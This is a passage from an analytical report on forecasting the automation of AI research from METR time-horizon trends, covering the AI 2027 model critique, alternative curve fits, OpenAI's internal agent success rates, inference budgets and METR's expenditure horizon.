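The most detailed public argument about this curve concerned the timelines model that the AI Futures Project published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. The model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading company can, but much faster and more cheaply. It started with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling that took 4.5 months. The forecasters gave a probability of 40% to 45% to the superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

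A computational physicist who writes as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, rearranged the formula to give the horizon at any time t:

horizon = starting horizon ÷ (1 − d × t ÷ T)^k

For a d of 0.1, k is about 6.6. The formula divides by zero when t reaches T ÷ d, which is 45 months with the model's numbers. For 2030, it gives a complex number. The date of the division by zero doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the threshold. titotal pointed out that, under this formula, an AI with a starting horizon of one nanosecond would still pass a trillion-year threshold before the end of 2029.

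titotal accepted that this did not rule the curve out, since a formula can be a good approximation for a few years and then fail. But it was an odd enough choice to need strong evidence, and titotal found none. The model also treated the 10% as exact, although few other numbers in it affected the result as much.

The authors argued for acceleration partly because companies had been releasing models sooner after training them. titotal replied that this was evidence against acceleration, because shorter delays move recent models earlier on a chart of release dates and make progress look faster than it was. Lifland agreed to drop the argument. titotal also doubted that long tasks become easier to learn, because AI learns from examples and there are far more tutorials for a one-week job than for a one-year job.

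The group paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The largest was in how the code estimated the speed-up from AI between the present and the arrival of a superhuman coder. The authors put the present speed-up at 1.1 times, and Lifland put the later one at 8.5. The code used the geometric mean of the two, 3.06, as the halfway value. Lifland had meant to subtract one from each speed-up, take the geometric mean and add one back, which gives 1.87. Correcting this alone made the median date nine months later. Together with other fixes prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the group's own, it moved the median of the time horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

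The group also admitted that the curve it had shown publicly did not come from the model, and that a separate bug had made it bend too sharply. It still defended the superexponential assumption, and AI Futures Project members thought they should have given it more than 45% probability.

The response to the nanosecond example was that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. On this view, doubling speed depends on how capable the AI is, so a weaker AI belongs at an earlier, slower point on the same curve. Suppose Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon in February 2026 was 6 hours instead of 12. Keeping the first doubling at 110 days would delay the date of a work-year horizon by only 50 days and leave the date of an infinite horizon unchanged. Moving back along the curve makes the doubling from 6 to 12 hours take 122 days, which delays every date by 122 days.

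This removes the absurdity, but the forecaster must know which doubling time belongs to which horizon. If METR's tasks are easier than real research work, for example, a measured doubling time of 110 days might correspond to a real-work horizon of 2 hours instead of 12, and the readings alone are not enough to determine which pairing to extend.

### One parameter, 21 years

Kwa examined that model's successor, the AI Futures Model of December 2025, while building his own. He found that changing its "doubling difficulty growth factor", which equals 1 − d, could move the Automated Coder milestone from 2028 to 2049. This is the clearest example in the debate of how much the shape of the curve can change a forecast date when the unit and the data stay fixed.

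The effect is large partly because the thresholds are high. Lifland estimated that an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of 125 years, about 14 doublings above 12 hours, and the table shows the effect of a 10% change per doubling over that many doublings. The model also assumes that computing power and the number of human researchers will grow more slowly in later years. Doublings still needed in the 2030s therefore take longer, which probably explains much of the delay to 2049.

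This is one reason Kwa, writing for METR, stopped using the time horizon. He suspects that it is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate the parameter precisely, and he expects direct measures such as coding uplift to give tighter ranges. His own model leaves the horizon out and assumes no superexponential growth in capability. Although Kwa was the lead author of METR's original time-horizon paper, he is rejecting the use of the measure in forecasts that depend on the trend's exact curvature, not in those that need only its general direction.

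### The case for flattening

Other critics expect the curve to flatten. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises quickly and then levels off, to the time horizons of 15 leading models up to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). Growth in hours is fastest at the curve's inflection point and slows afterwards. They estimated that this point fell on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had put it far in the future.

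The difference comes partly from how they measured the fit. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts equally for a model at 4 minutes and a model at 2 hours. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, so the newest models determine the fit almost entirely. Their sigmoid had an error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. The two methods minimise different errors, the sigmoid has more parameters, and they tested both on the data used to fit them.

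They also built a model to explain the slowdown. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for language models' basic ability and one for reasoning, the training that teaches a model to work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI's o1-preview introduced this training in September 2024. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for basic ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. In this model, reasoning arrived just as the older source of growth ran out, and progress will level off unless another breakthrough follows. The combined curve stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then fell away from it.

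Later models scored far above both the sigmoid and the two-part curve. A sigmoid reaches half its maximum at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the June 2025 inflection, and METR originally measured it at 138 minutes, so a sigmoid passing near that measurement would level off below about 4.6 hours. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4.8 hours before Ge and colleagues published in February 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours that month. The two-part curve was also too low, because METR's seven-month line reaches only about 5 hours by July 2026, and METR had measured Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more that spring.

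Ge and colleagues had asked for this kind of check, and said they were offering an alternative to METR's forecast, not a forecast of their own. Their fits failed the check, but the underlying argument could still be right about a later date. A sigmoid looks much like an exponential until it nears its inflection point, so the new readings show only that the slowdown had not happened yet. They also prove that a product of several staggered sigmoids grows exponentially at first and levels off after the last inflection. In that simplified version the growth rate can only fall over time, which conflicts with the faster growth in METR's readings after 2024. The fitted version avoids this conflict by letting reasoning rise at its own rate.

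A milder slowdown, like the one that the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* predicts for 2026 or 2027, fits the readings better. Suppose the horizon doubles every 110 days until the end of 2026 and every 196 days afterwards. It then reaches 96 hours on 1 January 2027 and a work-year in May 2029, 13 months later than at the faster rate. The forecast is sensitive to when the slowdown begins, which can't be determined from the readings so far.

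### Equal multiples are not equal steps

All these curves assume that a doubling means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen tested that assumption in October 2026. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a spline, a flexible curve that takes its shape from the data, and required only that average difficulty never fall as tasks get longer.

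The resulting curve has the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes described earlier. To check that they had not just fitted noise, the researchers repeatedly refitted the model without some families of tasks, then predicted the results on those families. Both versions of their model did better than the straight line on all 12 scores. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, largely from the GPT-4 era, while for the strongest AIs the methods gave nearly the same results.

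An AI needs only a small gain in ability to cross the flat stretch, so tenfold growth in its horizon over a few months may or may not mean that progress sped up, depending on where on the scale the growth took place. If ability rises steadily, the horizon will grow quickly through the flat stretch and then appear to slow down.

This doesn't account for the recent speed-up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours a year later. That is 3.7 doublings in 346 days, or one every 94 days, all past the flat stretch and in the range where the straight line fits well.

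Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's overall ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's method uses an AI's results on every task, so a short flat stretch has little effect on the total. METR's chart is therefore a good record of how fast ability on these tasks has grown, even where its values in minutes are wrong. Forecasters can trust its slope more than its values in hours, which is a problem for forecasts that use a number of hours as their threshold.

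The same analysis can be used to test the superexponential argument. Lifland's claim that later doublings need less progress implies that the difficulty curve flattens for long tasks. Between 30 minutes and about a day, the curve looks close to straight, which counts against a steady 10% reduction beginning at 15 minutes. But Lifland guessed that the effect starts at weeks or months, and METR's older tasks stop at about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve could be flat or steep beyond that range. If ability progresses steadily, a flat part would look like the start of a superexponential, and a steep part like the plateau that Ge and colleagues predicted.

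## Which tasks stand for AI research

The forecast dates so far come from software tasks that a program can score. AI research includes many such tasks, but it also requires choosing which experiments to run, judging whether a result is real, and making good use of limited computing power. Anyone who uses the software trend to date automated research assumes that AI will have these other skills by the time it can handle software tasks of the required length.

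### Horizons for other kinds of work

Time horizons vary widely between kinds of work. Kwa applied METR's method to other fields in 2025, and METR (2026) summarised the results in its note on the limits of the measure. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software. Horizons for visual computer use, in which the AI works from what is on a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models' vision was poor. METR also puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about 2 minutes, compared with the 122 minutes it had measured for the same model on software.

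Time horizons based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code, were almost four times as long as METR's in February 2026 and doubled about every five months.

Another series covers questions that a model must answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT). *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The horizon for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, was 3 minutes.

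The table sets these beside METR's software horizons, including the January 2026 figures that METR (2026) published with TH1.1.

| Kind of work | AI and date | Horizon at 50% success | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, TH1.1 | Claude Opus 4.5, January 2026 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 89 days since 2024, 131 days since 2023 |
| Software, METR's new suite | GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 | About a work week | 3.6 months |
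| WeirdML | Leading models, February 2026 | Almost 4 times METR's | About 5 months |
| Mathematics | Leading models, 2025 | Similar to software | – |
| Visual computer use | Leading models, 2025 | 40 to 100 times shorter than software | – |
| Answers without written reasoning | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Probably 15 to 40 minutes | 11 to 17 months (implied by an earlier forecast) |

A forecaster who chose visual computer use as the standard would start 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind one who chose software, or 19 to 24 months at 3.6 months per doubling. If Claude Opus 4.6's horizon in February 2026 was 48 hours on WeirdML, compared with 12 hours on METR's tasks, it needed 5.4 more doublings to reach a work-year. At five months per doubling, it would get there in May 2028. That is only a month after the date METR's tasks give with a 110-day doubling time, because WeirdML's longer starting horizon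 nearly offsets its slower growth.

The series without written reasoning shows how quickly such a trend can go out of date. Its researchers used data up to April 2026 to forecast a horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade, which implies a doubling every 11 to 17 months. GPT-6 Astra was probably already near 30 minutes in September 2026. The UK AI Security Institute also estimated 30 minutes, using only mathematics tasks.

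But the estimate depends heavily on an assumption. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 tests, so there were too few failures to determine the curve. A direct fit to the short-answer tests gave 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary tests, with tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate by three doublings, to 19 minutes. Results on individual tests ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen number puzzles to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in a record of an AI agent's actions. This series is also a poor stand-in for AI research, because an AI company has no reason to stop its models from writing out their reasoning while they do research.

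Some kinds of work may have no time horizon. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software jobs, and found that a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed. Price should roughly follow the hours a job takes, and METR's note does not explain the result. If longer jobs aren't harder for AI, there is no job length at which success falls to 50%, and so no horizon to extrapolate.

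### METR's tests of judgment

METR's software tasks probably favour AI in ways that matter for forecasts of research. METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do within a year or two. Companies can train models on any task that a program can score, and METR concedes in its note that this makes it hard to write such tasks without overestimating how models will perform on real work. METR also acknowledges, in a passage Witkin quotes, that few of its tasks require the AI to use a limited resource efficiently. This matters for AI research because much of a researcher's skill lies in deciding how to use scarce computing power.

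The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that depend on judgment. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, as its own researchers do, and staff scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR employees found none of the designs useful. It also says that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. These accounts are hard to reconcile, unless a design could be competent enough to pass without being one METR would want to use.

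In another task, people scored philosophical arguments better than models did. The task probably used the same material as Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a test that METR (2026) ran in September when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release. That test draws on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. Scoring arguments resembles telling a good research idea from a plausible bad one before any experiment has settled the matter, a part of research that coding tests leave out.

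These results are more relevant to automated research than anything on the software chart, but they are harder to turn into a forecast date. Improving from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" took a year, but nobody knows how many such steps remain or whether the next will take as long. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to check.

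METR also tests models on the NanoGPT speedrun, which is closer to research and does have a unit. In this public competition, volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible on fixed hardware, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each to improve it. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains beyond random noise, while GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster.

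METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, so the two better models did the equivalent of 16 and 24 hours of human research. That is similar to the best software horizons METR had measured by the spring, so on this task research doesn't seem to lag far behind coding. However, METR calls its estimate of human effort very uncertain. In the speedrun, a program can measure whether an idea worked, but most research ideas are harder to judge. The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI's ideas could in principle go into the project, but many weren't very original.

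### What agents complete inside OpenAI

Companies can avoid having to choose representative tasks by recording how well agents do the work their own researchers give them. In September 2026, OpenAI published monthly success rates for January to July, and in November it extended the series and revised its method. It reported that success rates rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

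The change in the horizon can be roughly estimated from those four percentages by placing each group of tasks at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing METR's logistic curve through the two points for each month.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2 to 4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4 to 8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
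| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

On OpenAI's real work, the horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, not much slower than the 3.6 months on METR's tasks, but the horizon at 80% success hardly grew. The two rates differ because the odds of success improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. This matters for forecasts because forecasters usually assume that the choice between 50% and 80% affects only the starting horizon, not its growth rate, which is true on METR's tasks.

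The 80% row is fragile because it relies on extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes and its doubling time would be under eight months.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the same data, adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories, with 69% for communication, 58%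 for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Some of the lowest rates are for engineering that a software horizon is supposed to represent, so the benchmark may be a flawed guide even to coding.

### Naam's gap of 33 times

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* makes the most forceful criticism of software horizons as a guide to research. It gives 80% horizons for real research work of 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from a single-period chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. The matching horizons on METR's tasks, which Naam inferred from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, were about 9 hours and 6 hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

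That gap of five doublings delays a forecast by 18 months only if real-work horizons grow as fast as METR's. If they grow much more slowly, as Naam argues, the delay is longer and grows as the threshold rises. The table below starts in mid-October 2026 and gives the date when the 80% horizon reaches 167 hours, or one work-month.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 8.8 hours (inferred for METR's tasks) | 3.6 months | January 2028 |
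| 16 minutes (OpenAI's real work) | 3.6 months | July 2029 |
| 16 minutes | 5 months | August 2030 |
| 16 minutes | 19 months | 2041 |

Slower growth on real tasks can therefore lengthen the delay by another year or by another twelve years. The last row depends on the fragile 80% estimate, but it shows why Naam puts so much weight on the slow growth he found between June and October.

### Replies to Naam

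One reply is that the two scales count hours differently, since METR says that engineers at AI companies would be faster than its testers. Naam allows that experts could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own staff, that could explain 3.3 of the five doublings. The real difference in performance would then be about 3.3 times, or six months of progress.

That wouldn't bring the date of automated research closer, since an AI still has to do the work that company staff do. But it affects which forecasts Naam's argument undermines. Forecasters who knew about the difference may already have set their thresholds high to allow for it, and *AI 2027* had said that benchmark times and real ones might differ a lot. At 33 to 1, Kokotajlo's threshold of one year on METR's scale is equivalent to about 61 hours of OpenAI's work, or a week and a half. Adding five doublings to his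 forecast would count the same gap twice, unless he should have required much more than 61 hours. The objection has more force against anyone who takes a work-month on METR's chart to mean a month of a researcher's job.

Ambiguous requests and broken tools could also explain part of the gap. Some tasks that researchers give to agents are impossible as stated, and such failures can happen on a ten-minute task as easily as on a long one. Suppose 10% of tasks are impossible. To succeed on 80% overall, an agent must succeed on 89% of the rest. With the logistic exponent s at 1, that halves the 80% horizon, while the 50% horizon falls by only a fifth. Naam raised his OpenAI figure to 16 minutes to allow for such failures and says the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much. It could still affect the trend. If these failures stay as common while agents improve at everything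 else, they will slow the growth of the 80% horizon much more than that of the 50% horizon, a pattern that the OpenAI data appear to show.

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they gave agents harder four-hour tasks in October than in March, the measured success rate understates the improvement. But researchers presumably delegate the tasks they expect an agent to manage, so the published success rate could be higher than the rate across all their work.

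The comparison also depends on an inference, because Naam didn't use a METR measurement for the models in OpenAI's October data. He reads 4 hours from METR's chart for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's 16 minutes is 15 times shorter than that, a gap of nearly four doublings instead of five, although a newer model would presumably do better than Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. The real-work series are also short, with four months of slow growth at OpenAI and a single period at Google.

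Another reply is that the horizons are short but don't matter much. Eight days before METR published its new suite, Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised and was improving faster. He based this on METR's investigation of Anthropic, which he read as showing that AI labour had roughly doubled the speed of progress. If he is right, agents can greatly speed up research while failing most half-day tasks, because people split up the work, check it and try again.

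OpenAI's survey of 101 research staff supports him to some extent. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep advanced coding agents for three months. If output is proportional to headcount, a team that would break even on that trade produces about 1.7 times as much per person with AI as without. The survey question resembles the test for an Automated Coder, which would need an answer of 100%. However, the survey covered researchers as well as engineers, and losing staff for three months is easier than losing them permanently.

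A time horizon does not directly measure research speed. METR notes that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An agent that needs help half as often may need more help each time, because its mistakes are more complicated.

### Coding or the slowest skill

The case for coding as the standard is strongest when the milestone is itself about coding. An Automated Coder doesn't have to choose experiments, so a forecaster has no reason to wait for AI to acquire good research judgment. Software horizons also have the longest data series, and their growth rate is much better known than any alternative's. Faster coding helps with the rest of research too. For example, OpenAI's researchers could test experimental tools in a day instead of several.

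The date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, or for the automation of all AI research, depends on the last necessary skill to be automated. Suppose a project requires an agent to build a training environment, launch a run and monitor it. With OpenAI's success rates of 29%, 35% and 79% for these tasks, and independent failures, an agent would complete all three without help 8% of the time. Perfect monitoring would raise that only to 10%, while building environments as reliably as it monitors runs would raise it to 22%. Averaging the three success rates hides the effect of the weaker skills, and so does measuring only the most advanced skill.

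A company could sometimes work around an AI's weak skill. If AI is bad at picking promising ideas but can test them cheaply, the company can run many more experiments and keep whatever works, as in the NanoGPT speedrun. This requires a quick, reliable measure of success and enough computing power. Training a frontier model is expensive and slow, so at that scale a company can test only a few ideas and has to choose them well.

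OpenAI staff think people are still better than AI at choosing which ideas to pursue. The researchers who handled post-training and safety for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra said that people came up with all the main ideas and AI helped carry them out. Some pre-training researchers had developed solutions jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ideas. Another pre-training researcher still felt better than the models at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

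## How spending on inference changes the trend

An AI agent's inference budget is the limit on the tokens, money or time it may use on one task. A tight limit cuts off attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, so every time horizon depends on the budget behind it. METR's chart does not give that budget beside the headline figure. If budgets have been growing, part of the rise in time horizons comes from higher spending, and extending the trend line also assumes that spending will keep growing.

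### What budgets the testers allow

METR's original time-horizon paper set token limits high enough for the success rate to reach a plateau, where extra tokens no longer help (quoted in METR's July 2026 review of ways to measure agents). After its runs, METR checks whether the limit was high enough. The headline horizon is therefore meant to measure the best a model can do, regardless of cost.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured horizons on hacking tasks at a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens and estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. A fixed budget makes models easier to compare, and a low one leaves enough failures to measure. METR quotes AISI as explaining that, without the limit, models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon.

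### How success rises with tokens

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published in March 2026, reports tests with a limit of 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Older models had gained less from extra budget because they lost track of long tasks or failed to recover from mistakes.

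Long tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts them off first. One AISI test, a simulated attack called The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the leading models' 80% horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14.

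The gains from larger budgets vary widely between subjects. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, with larger budgets than usual. The last column of the table shows each gain relative to the increase in budget, because some budgets rose far more than others.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (upper end) | New budget | Gain in percentage points | Gain per tenfold increase |
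|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that larger budgets add little on the two software benchmarks. But on Terminal-Bench the budget rose by only a third, and all six models were still improving at the limit. Scores had nearly levelled off only on SWE-Bench Pro. The FrontierMath figure comes from just 12 problems and is very uncertain.

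Extra tokens help most when an agent can tell a good attempt from a bad one. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit up to 999 answers, and in half the runs told them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, agents gained 15.5 points from the larger budget with this feedback and 8.3 points without the feedback. A researcher choosing between two ideas gets no such feedback, so larger budgets may help less with that part of research than with coding.

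Spending more on inference for an old model is also an expensive substitute for building a new one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that, for models from every release period it examined, performance levelled off at some number of tokens. A model trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 25 times as much inference to get the same result.

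### Three trends from the same models

A forecaster can draw three trend lines from the same models. The first shows the horizon at a fixed budget. The second shows the horizon at whatever budget gives the best score, which is what METR aims for. The third shows the longest task that AI can complete for no more than a person would cost.

The horizon on METR's new suite doubles every 3.6 months, or 3.33 times a year. Suppose, for illustration, that budgets triple each year and the horizon grows as the square root of the budget, so quadrupling the budget doubles the horizon. Tripling the budget then multiplies the horizon by 1.73, which is 0.79 doublings. The other 2.54 doublings a year would come from better models, so the doubling time at a fixed budget would be 4.7 months. AISI's sevenfold gain from twenty times the tokens implies a slightly steeper curve. On that curve, spending would account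 for 1.03 doublings a year, and the doubling time at a fixed budget would be 5.2 months.

The equal-cost line depends on whether budgets per task grow faster than horizons. Suppose that in September 2026 the best model had a 40-hour horizon and its budget for a 40-hour task equalled a person's pay for the same work. At 3.33 doublings a year, the horizon grows tenfold annually. If the budget triples each year, the AI becomes cheaper than a person for each hour of work replaced, so cost does not delay the forecast. If the budget grows twentyfold each year, the AI's cost per hour replaced doubles annually, and a company that won't pay more than a person's wage falls behind the headline trend.

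| Invented budget growth | Work-year at the best-score budget | At a fixed budget | At the same cost as a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | May 2028 | November 2028 | May 2028 |
| Twentyfold a year | May 2028 | June 2031 | January 2029 |

In the second row, the equal-cost line rises twice as fast as the fixed-budget line. When better models double the horizon at a given budget, the person's pay for the longer task also doubles, so the AI's budget can increase. The larger budget lengthens the horizon again, and these repeated gains multiply the original horizon by four in total.

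In AISI's measurements, the fixed-budget trend depends on the budget chosen. For models released in the year to July 2026, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. Applying this difference to AISI's earlier 4.7-month estimate, which covers a longer period, gives a doubling time of very roughly 2.9 months. A forecaster who fixes a small budget to remove the effect of spending may therefore miss real improvement in the models.

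### What an hour of AI work costs

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord examined whether costs were growing faster than horizons. He estimated that the number of tokens agents generated per task had grown about 100,000-fold in seven years. METR's horizon had grown about 9,000-fold, from two seconds to nearly five hours. Agents had therefore come to use roughly ten times as many tokens for each hour a task would take a human.

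Ord measures hourly cost, which is the cost of an attempt at a task divided by the hours the task takes a person. An agent that spends $30 on a task that takes a person two hours costs $15 an hour, however long the agent runs. Ord used a METR chart that showed how each model's horizon grew with spending. He could not use METR's total bills, because METR often keeps agents running well past the point where the horizon plateaus, to make sure they have reached it. On each model's curve he marked a "sweet spot", where the hourly cost was lowest, and a saturation point, where 10% more spending lengthened the horizon by only 1%.

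People cost about $120 an hour on this chart. At their sweet spots, models cost from 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3). Costs rose steeply as models approached their limits. Grok 4 reached $13 an hour at the start of its plateau. GPT-5 cost $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that METR's trend was partly driven by unsustainable spending.

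He listed several weaknesses in this analysis. The chart covered few models, and METR had estimated OpenAI's prices from those of an earlier model, so the estimates could be several times too high. He also compared hourly cost with horizon length instead of release date, which leaves the rate of increase over time unknown. Some models gave an answer only at the last moment, which made their curves harder to read and suggests that METR may have stopped GPT-5 before it reached its plateau.

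AISI's costs for hacking tasks are the best evidence against Ord's conclusion. In March, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. By July, the leading models had an 80% horizon of 14 hours at that token limit. A person paid $120 an hour would cost $1,680 for 14 hours, while a $60 run would cost about $4 an hour. The costs and the horizon come from different sets of models, and the newer ones may cost more per token, but they would have to cost 28 times as much for a $60 run to cost as much as a person.

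AISI's data on token use are less clear. Across 289 software and hacking tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed rose with the time a person would take, raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1. Tokens per hour of human work therefore stayed roughly the same or fell as tasks got longer. But AISI also gives a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Each step multiplies the tokens by about a thousand and the human time by only 40 to 60, so tokens per hour of human work would rise steeply. In July AISI had not published the full analysis, which might explain the difference.

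### METR's expenditure horizon

In July, METR (2026) directly compared agents and people using a measure it calls the expenditure horizon, the amount of money at which both would achieve the same improvement on a problem. Agents achieve more than people for the same money below that amount and less above it. METR expects this crossover because agents make quick early gains and then stall, while people keep finding improvements.

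METR's test case was the NanoGPT speedrun described earlier. To estimate the human curve, it interviewed two of the most productive contributors about six of their improvements. Together these had taken about 140 hours and made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also asked an AI model to estimate the hours behind every improvement from the code and discussions. This gave 10 hours for each 1%, but the model had underestimated the work on those six improvements, and correcting for that raised the figure to about 16. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 for each 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

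That figure is probably too low, because it leaves out much of the reading and thinking behind the successful ideas. One contributor estimated that he spent about 500 hours over a year thinking and talking about the project. But the cost of a 1% gain hardly changed as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, so a straight line is a reasonable approximation over that range.

The $10,000 limit for each of the six AI models covered tokens and the 32 specialised processors that agents could use for experiments, and runs lasted up to five days. Training times vary randomly, so METR reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had expenditure horizons of zero, and the other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest, and at $3,300 it and a person would each have made training about 1.3% faster. With $10,000, a person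 would have made training 4% faster, but Opus 4.8 made it only 1.5% faster.

These horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR says the models' ranking stays roughly the same under these changes, although the two swap places in the first row. The $14,400 figure is above the spending limit, so it depends on an assumption about how Opus 4.8 would have performed with a larger budget. The highest and lowest estimates for Opus 4.8 differ by a factor of 120, or nearly seven doublings, which would be about two years of progress at 3.6 months per doubling.

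METR thinks its setup wasted money because agents had constant access to the processors and ran many experiments. Cheaper runs would not change the result much, however, because the agents had mostly stopped finding improvements. The speedrun's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth adding to the project. Most of the agents' ideas were small adjustments to settings that would be less useful for training other models. The starting code already included some AI-written improvements, which probably lowered the agents' results, but any training that companies did on the speedrun would have raised them.

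The expenditure horizon is anchored in dollars, which mean the same thing for a person and an agent, but it doesn't yet provide a forecast date. Two of the six readings are zero, and a quantity can't double from zero. METR also expects the measure to break down once agents match people at every budget, because the curves will no longer cross. If that happened across all of frontier AI research, many definitions would count the research as automated, so the milestone would have no dollar threshold, just as an AI that could complete every task would have no finite time horizon. The Decoder notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, so the best models may already do better.

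### Whether falling prices cancel the effect

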